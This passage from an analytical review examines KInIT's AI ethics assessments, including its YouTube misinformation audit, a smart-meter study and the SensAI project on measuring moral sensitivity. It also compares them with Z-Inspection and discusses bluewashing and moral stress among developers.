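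KInIT counted 2 "Very High" and 18 "High" risks and advised Elv.ai to start with the most imminent. It also recommended workshops to validate the results with stakeholders, including indirect stakeholders who are highly affected. The workshops could begin to make up for these stakeholders' absence from the assessment. KInIT also advised Elv.ai to measure the effect of the countermeasures and to write notes explaining the system's benefits and limits in suitable language.

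KInIT has not published the list of risks, the countermeasures, or any changes that Elv.ai made. It credits the system with "high accuracy" but also lists inaccurate categorisation of users among the main problems, and it gives no error rate for either claim. Miroslava Filčáková, Elv.ai's chief technical officer, said the assessment had opened up new perspectives and given form to things the team already had in mind. Her second point is consistent with the overlap between the company's early concerns and the findings.

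### Smart meters at an electricity supplier

A smart meter normally records a household's total electricity use. Non-intrusive load monitoring can infer from this total which appliances are running, because appliances such as kettles and fridges draw power in different patterns. This can help people save energy, but it may also reveal when they wake up, cook or go away.

Gavornik, Podrouzek and colleagues (2024) studied the ethics of this technique in *Beyond privacy and security*, working with an electricity supplier that was piloting it. They surveyed the literature on smart metering and load monitoring and combined the results with those of workshops at the supplier. From these they identified 19 broad themes, which they compared with the practitioners' views and matched with the seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

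Privacy and security were the most widely discussed issues. The authors consider many others equally important, including algorithmic bias, uneven access to infrastructure, and loss of human control and autonomy. For example, a model trained mostly on modern homes might misread the appliances in older ones, and households without a smart meter could not benefit.

The literature survey is a useful addition to the team's usual method because other researchers may have described harms that workshop participants don't think of. Reading takes fewer resources than interviewing customers, but it cannot show what this supplier's customers would object to. The number of themes is a poor guide to how serious each one is. The study mainly contributes an overview of issues for the industry rather than a record of changes to the supplier's pilot.

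### The audit of YouTube

The team also counts a KInIT research project among its assessments. For *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) built bots that posed as YouTube users. Each bot watched up to 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, and then up to 40 debunking it. The debunking videos generally reduced the misinformation that YouTube offered, though the effect varied by topic. Overall, the researchers found little improvement since a similar study in 2019.

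The researchers examined the ethics of their own conduct in a series of data ethics workshops. They identified platform users, annotators, content creators and other researchers as the most affected groups, and chose countermeasures for the main risks. Podroužek co-wrote the paper. The description of the workshops does not include ALTAI or risk scores, so the workshops may have differed from the later assessments for companies.

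One risk was that the researchers would wrongly label a video as misinformation and its creator as a conspiracy theorist. Five annotators labelled 2,914 videos and judged that 244 promoted misinformation. Usually one person labelled each video and flagged any doubts, and others then checked the doubtful cases until they agreed. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but if an annotator mislabelled a video without having doubts, nobody else would have checked it.

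The researchers also worried that their bots would make misinformation more popular, so they chose videos with at least 1,000 views, told annotators to watch each video online no more than once (or twice for a second check), and deleted the bots' watch history after each round. The effect on any single video was probably small, because the ten bots on each topic would have added about ten views, or at most about 1%.

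The annotators were also authors of the study, so they could help design their own protection, which people at risk can rarely do. They followed daily routines with breaks, and the team advised watching for changes in their beliefs. A survey at the end found that none of them tended to believe in conspiracy theories. However, Tomlein and colleagues report no survey from before the work began, and researchers who study misinformation were unlikely to adopt such beliefs anyway. The study describes no specific countermeasure for the other researchers it lists among the most affected.

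## How to tell whether an assessment has worked

The YouTube audit could report what was done about its risks because the researchers were assessing their own study. When the team assesses a company's product, outsiders see much less. An assessment can identify risks, improve the system, or teach its makers to notice moral problems by themselves, and it can do one of these without the others. For example, a company may fix everything on its list because a facilitator suggested it, yet learn nothing it can apply to its next product. Developers may learn a great deal but have no authority to change anything.

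### The evidence for each result

It is harder for a company to prove that its risk register is good than to prove that it has one. One check would be to have another group, with a different facilitator, assess the same system separately. If the two groups listed very different risks, the findings would depend heavily on who took part. KInIT's case descriptions include no such comparison.

To show that the system changed, a company could publish error rates from before and after the assessment, or the tasks its developers completed. It would also have to show that the assessment caused the change. Elv.ai, for example, had already raised several of its concerns before the workshops. A company could easily address this problem by writing down its planned changes before the first meeting. For the company products, the public record includes only recommendations and planned tasks.

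The ability to notice problems is the hardest to show. Someone would have to test the developers before and after the workshops, preferably alongside similar developers who had none, and test them again months later on an unfamiliar system. The public evidence instead consists of statements from clients, such as Seesame's remark that it now thought about how software could affect people's lives. These statements are some evidence, since people can often tell when they have started thinking about something new. But KInIT chose which ones to publish, and a participant who found the workshops a waste of time would probably not appear on its website.

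The team's own observations are a little more informative than evidence of satisfaction, because they describe a change in what people said. In its work on smart meters, KInIT noticed that developers often first described their worries as matters of security or privacy, and that the deeper moral issues emerged through reflection, for example in workshops. However, an ethicist was guiding the conversation, so this does not show that the developers would have recognized those issues on their own.

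### Why the team turned to moral sensitivity

In their 2024 conference paper, Gavornik and Podroužek connect the workshops to a dispute within AI ethics. Most work in the field starts from principles, but a growing number of critics want more virtue ethics, which concerns people's character and their practical wisdom, meaning the ability to act well in a particular situation. Gavornik and Podroužek think an assessment can combine the two approaches, because the principles provide topics and participants exercise their judgement by discussing them. They add that researchers have proposed several ways to develop practical wisdom among AI practitioners but have seldom tested them.

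Moral sensitivity gave them something more testable. They use a version with three stages: recognising an ethical issue, working out what it involves in the case at hand, and judging what to do. A researcher could look for each stage in a design team, whereas it is hard to know where to start with wisdom.

The same two authors wrote a 2025 preprint, *Towards Moral Sensitivity in AI Practice*, and gave a talk that year on using moral sensitivity to evaluate AI ethics tools. KInIT lists the talk in *V2.1 Správa o výsledkoch komunikácie, diseminácie a využitia výsledkov projektu*, a Slovak report on the publications and publicity of its SensAI project. The 18-month project began in January 2025. According to KInIT's project page, SensAI aims to identify measurable components of moral sensitivity and develop ways to monitor it over the long term.

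SensAI builds on ALFIE, the European project whose AutoML component the team assessed. ALFIE includes an online forum where citizens, AI professionals and policymakers discuss ethics and law, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. KInIT leads ALFIE's analysis of ethical principles for AI and how well they work in practice. This analysis is based on the assumption that an effective ethics tool should help makers recognise, interpret and take account of the moral side of their work. If that is right, a measure of moral sensitivity could help evaluate many ethics tools besides KInIT's workshops.

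### The seven components

Narrowly defined, moral sensitivity is little more than noticing that a situation has a moral side. KInIT's final SensAI report of June 2026 defines it more broadly, with seven components. The examples below, which are not from the report, concern a bank whose loan model gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment history.

| Component | What it involves | Example |
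|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Noticing that a situation has a moral side | A developer realises that many of the gaps belong to parents who stayed at home with children |
| Ascribing importance | Judging how much the problem matters | She thinks it serious enough to raise before the release |
| Framing | Working out what kind of moral problem it is | She calls it possible discrimination against women, while a colleague calls it noisy data |
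| Taking others' perspective | Seeing the situation as the people affected would | She imagines being refused without explanation after returning to a steady job |
| Resolving trade-offs | Weighing values that conflict | The team compares a fairer model with a slightly more accurate one |
| Foresight | Anticipating later and indirect effects | She expects some refused applicants to turn to expensive lenders, fall behind, and look like worse risks in future data |
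| Judgement | Deciding what ought to be done | The team stops using the gaps and has a person review borderline refusals |

A useful test should report the components separately. Someone may be excellent at weighing values but never notice that there are any to weigh, and a single total score would hide this.

The broad definition also covers so much of moral reasoning that one could ask whether it differs from practical wisdom. KInIT compared it with three models of practical wisdom and found it closest to the Common Wisdom Model, which emphasises looking at a situation from several angles and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. KInIT concluded that moral sensitivity is a separate, narrower skill that is specific to AI work and does not require a complete idea of the good life or a well-formed character.

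KInIT accepts that this skill does not guarantee right action. The developer at the bank might see the whole problem and keep quiet because her manager wants to launch on Monday. In *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe studied structured ethical discussions at a bank and hoped to cultivate virtues including fortitude, which none of KInIT's seven components covers.

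### What existing tests measure

KInIT reviewed 29 instruments for measuring moral sensitivity or related abilities, from fields including healthcare, education, business, accounting and engineering. Vignettes (short scenarios with a moral problem) appear in 23 of them, 13 use rating scales, 11 include interviews or other qualitative elements, and 5 ask people to rate or rank arguments. Many combine several methods. None directly measures the moral sensitivity of AI developers.

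It makes sense that scenarios are so common. People can rate their own moral sensitivity in a questionnaire, but those who overlook moral problems do not know how many they have overlooked.

KInIT examined the Moral Competence Test by Georg Lind, which has two stories. In one, a doctor helps a terminally ill patient in severe pain to die. In the other, employees break into their managers' office to find proof that the company has been secretly listening to them. Respondents rate arguments for and against each decision. Their score depends on how consistently they judge the arguments by quality, whichever side they agree with.

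KInIT decided that AI researchers could not simply adopt this test. Both stories make it fairly clear who is acting and what will follow, while responsibility for an AI system is spread across developers, data scientists, managers and others. The moral question may be hidden in a technical choice, such as how to measure a model's success. The people harmed may be far away, and the harm may come much later. There may be several defensible answers, and deadlines or clients may limit what developers can do. KInIT wants scenarios that reflect all of this and rules out those with one obvious decision-maker.

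Some SensAI researchers have already worked with the Moral Competence Test at a Slovak medical school, where they helped prepare a way to track students' moral competence over the years. Early results do not clearly support the hypothesis that it declines during medical school. Still, researchers took a decline seriously, so improvement can't be assumed, and that is a good reason to test people before any training. The same design would suit KInIT's workshops.

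### The best available starting point

KInIT judged that the most promising basis for a new test was the Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument (EERI), which Zhu and colleagues published in 2014. It comes from engineering and deals with project-based design teams. Respondents read realistic scenarios, rate the ethical issues on a five-point scale, and rank the top four. They also discuss their decisions in light of existing ethical guidelines.

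According to KInIT, EERI largely covers six of the seven components. It also covers how teams work together, problems within a company, and effects on society. KInIT would still have to rewrite EERI's scenarios and questions for AI.

The components leave out foresight, which is a serious gap. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a city's technical team that built a model to measure the usable width of pavements, so that wheelchair users could plan their routes. The team realised only after developing the model that it could also detect badly parked bikes and misplaced flowerpots, and so help the city fine people without making the pavements more accessible. The team meant well and was already thinking about the people affected, so it would probably have done well on several of the other components.

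I also doubt that rating issues is a good way to measure awareness, since respondents can see from the questions what they were supposed to notice. KInIT's proposed test largely avoids this by asking them to find the issues first. It has four parts:

1. **Scenario.** Respondents read about a realistic situation in the development or use of an AI system. It should leave room for different interpretations and should not test whether they know the rules.
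2. **Identification.** They list the people affected, the possible benefits and harms, and the values at stake. KInIT is particularly interested in whether they think of groups the scenario leaves out. This part covers awareness, framing, perspective-taking and foresight.
3. **Rating and ranking.** They rate what they have found and choose what matters most for the decision. This part covers ascribing importance, resolving trade-offs and judgement.
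4. **Reflection.** In a discussion or individual interview, they explain how they understood the situation and why they answered as they did. This can reveal assumptions that the earlier answers hide.

A scenario based on the pavement model, for example, might mention wheelchair users and city planners but not cyclists. A respondent who brought up fines for badly parked bikes would show foresight.

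KInIT proposes this test but reports no results, and it gives no sample scenario or scoring rules. The identification part looks easiest to score, because independent raters could judge the answers without knowing whether they were written before or after the workshops. But the rating and ranking part deliberately has no right answer, so a different ranking after the workshops would not by itself be an improvement.

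KInIT also warns against taking individual items from existing instruments, because each instrument has its own internal logic. Its proposal nonetheless combines elements of EERI, the Moral Competence Test and several other methods. This may well be the best option, but KInIT cannot assume that evidence for the older tests applies to the new one.

Another difficulty is that the test resembles the workshops, where participants also list the people affected and decide which risks matter most. KInIT considers the similarity promising, but it could mean that participants score better mainly because they have practised the exercise. It would help to test them months later on a different kind of product and to count how often they raise ethical concerns in ordinary meetings. Assessments can also be small, with only seven participants at Xolution, so researchers would need to combine results from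 many of them to tell a real effect from chance.

### Ethics shopping and bluewashing

Companies can also use ethics assessments to look better than they are. Gavornik and colleagues discuss two ways of doing this, both taken from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In ethics shopping, an organisation adopts only the principles and recommendations that require the least change. In ethics bluewashing, it pretends to be ethical by taking superficial measures or making claims it cannot support. A company would be shopping if it printed a notice about its face recognition cameras but ignored the advice to offer another entrance. It would also be bluewashing if it then advertised the system as "ethically assessed".

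Gavornik and colleagues consider both an imminent threat to all ethics-based assessments and believe ALTAI's vagueness contributes to them. They propose linking principles to specific risks and to countermeasures built into the system, and using outside facilitators. They say concrete countermeasures can combat the problem "at least partially".

I think that is about right. A company can evade "respect privacy" more easily than "delete the images after 24 hours", and a facilitator can object when it chooses the most convenient interpretation. But the company can still adopt only the cheap countermeasures from its risk matrix, and customers cannot tell if it does not publish the matrix. A flattering quotation on a website without a list of risks gives them little protection against bluewashing.

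The argument also depends on the facilitators being independent. KInIT's facilitators do not work for the client, but Innovatrics is a declared partner of the institute, and KInIT researchers helped build Seesame's tool. A research partner may understand the product better and get franker answers. It may also hesitate to recommend that the client abandon a profitable use of the product, especially if it hopes to work with the client again. There is no published evidence that KInIT softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders could hardly detect it without seeing the full registers. Someone with no ties to KInIT or the client could review each register, even if trade secrets prevented its publication.

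### How Z-Inspection handles independence

Z-Inspection, another process for assessing AI systems, also starts from the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) describes what Z-Inspection's developers and users learned from assessing four healthcare systems and one environmental monitoring system. The experts who carry out an assessment check for conflicts of interest before they begin. They are not paid for the assessment, and neither they nor the Z-Inspection initiative takes money from the system's owners. In one case the AI was already on sale, so the assessors kept its original developers off the team.

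The assessors also noticed that owners tended to control how their system's intended use and the people it would affect were described. They now ask owners for precise claims backed by evidence. In later assessments, groups with different backgrounds, such as radiologists and machine learning experts, wrote separate preliminary reports before comparing them. In the largest assessment, of a system that estimates lung damage in COVID-19 patients, more than 40 experts identified over 50 issues.

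Z-Inspection's greatest advantage over KInIT's published practice is that it publishes detailed case descriptions and results in open-access, peer-reviewed articles. Readers can disagree with a particular finding, which is rarely possible with KInIT's assessments of companies. The comparison is slightly unfair, since medical researchers are used to publishing and a small software company has to worry about competitors. Z-Inspection's experts also sometimes have to sign non-disclosure agreements that limit what they can publish.

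Vetter and colleagues call the Z-Inspection assessments independent, but they also say that all of them were self-assessments carried out with the owners, which limits their independence. An owner can withhold information or ignore the advice, and Vetter and colleagues admit that getting owners to act on recommendations remains an open problem. Because the assessments relied on volunteers, they also lacked enough qualified people for code reviews, security reviews or attempts to attack the systems.

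The published articles provide much better evidence about the risks than about whether anyone fixed them. Vetter and colleagues do give one example of an effect. Experts disagreed about a tool for detecting skin cancer, and their discussion helped the tool's owners refine its main goal.

KInIT could adopt the conflict checks and publish more without changing its workshops much. Excluding a product's developers would be a bigger change, because the workshops are supposed to teach those developers to notice problems.

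### When people notice more than they can change

Makers who notice more problems may also feel worse. Rattay and colleagues studied what happened when the technical team behind the pavement model adopted an ethics toolkit that the city had developed. The toolkit is unrelated to KInIT, but its workshops are similar to KInIT's. Participants agree on what a project is for, connect it to a set of values, rate themselves on each value, list the risks and choose ways to reduce them.

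One of the researchers joined the city's innovation department for five weeks and attended meetings online for about three months before and after. The researchers recorded 13 formal interviews and observed 30 team meetings, among other sessions. They focused on one committed team with five core members, which kept using the toolkit after its training.

The toolkit worked in several ways. The team repeated the workshops for new projects, turned ideas into ordinary tasks and pushed for changes. But its members became anxious and frustrated, and were convinced they were doing something wrong. Rattay and colleagues call this moral stress, a term from psychology for the anxiety people feel when they are unsure whether they can meet their moral obligations.

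Much of it fell on the member responsible for ethics, whom the researchers call Nadine. She rewrote ideas from the workshops as tasks for the team's backlog, and had to decide how much of each idea to keep. She disliked the title "Ethics Owner" because "it feels heavy". The whole team also had doubts about projects it had no authority to stop. Members questioned, for instance, why the city needed its own version of ChatGPT, but managers or politicians made those decisions.

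The problem of authority also occurs outside this city. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster identifies "power to act" as one of four common barriers to responsible AI.

Rattay and colleagues consider moral stress an unavoidable part of becoming more sensitive, and a sign of growth rather than failure. If they are right, satisfaction is a poor measure of KInIT's workshops, because participants who leave pleased and reassured may have learned less than those who leave worried. Worry is not a good measure either, because a badly run workshop can also upset people. Evaluators could ask participants about stress separately, and ask whether they have been able to do anything about the problems they noticed.

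The study covers one unusually supportive team and has no comparison group, so it cannot establish how common moral stress is or how much of it the toolkit caused. In a less friendly workplace, people might feel more moral stress or stop using the toolkit. Rattay and colleagues recommend debriefing sessions and support from the top of the organisation, since a technical team cannot change the organisation by itself. A company that plans to put its countermeasures into a backlog, as Seesame did, could decide before the last workshop who will write the tasks, how much time that person will get, and which manager must respond when the team objects to a project.
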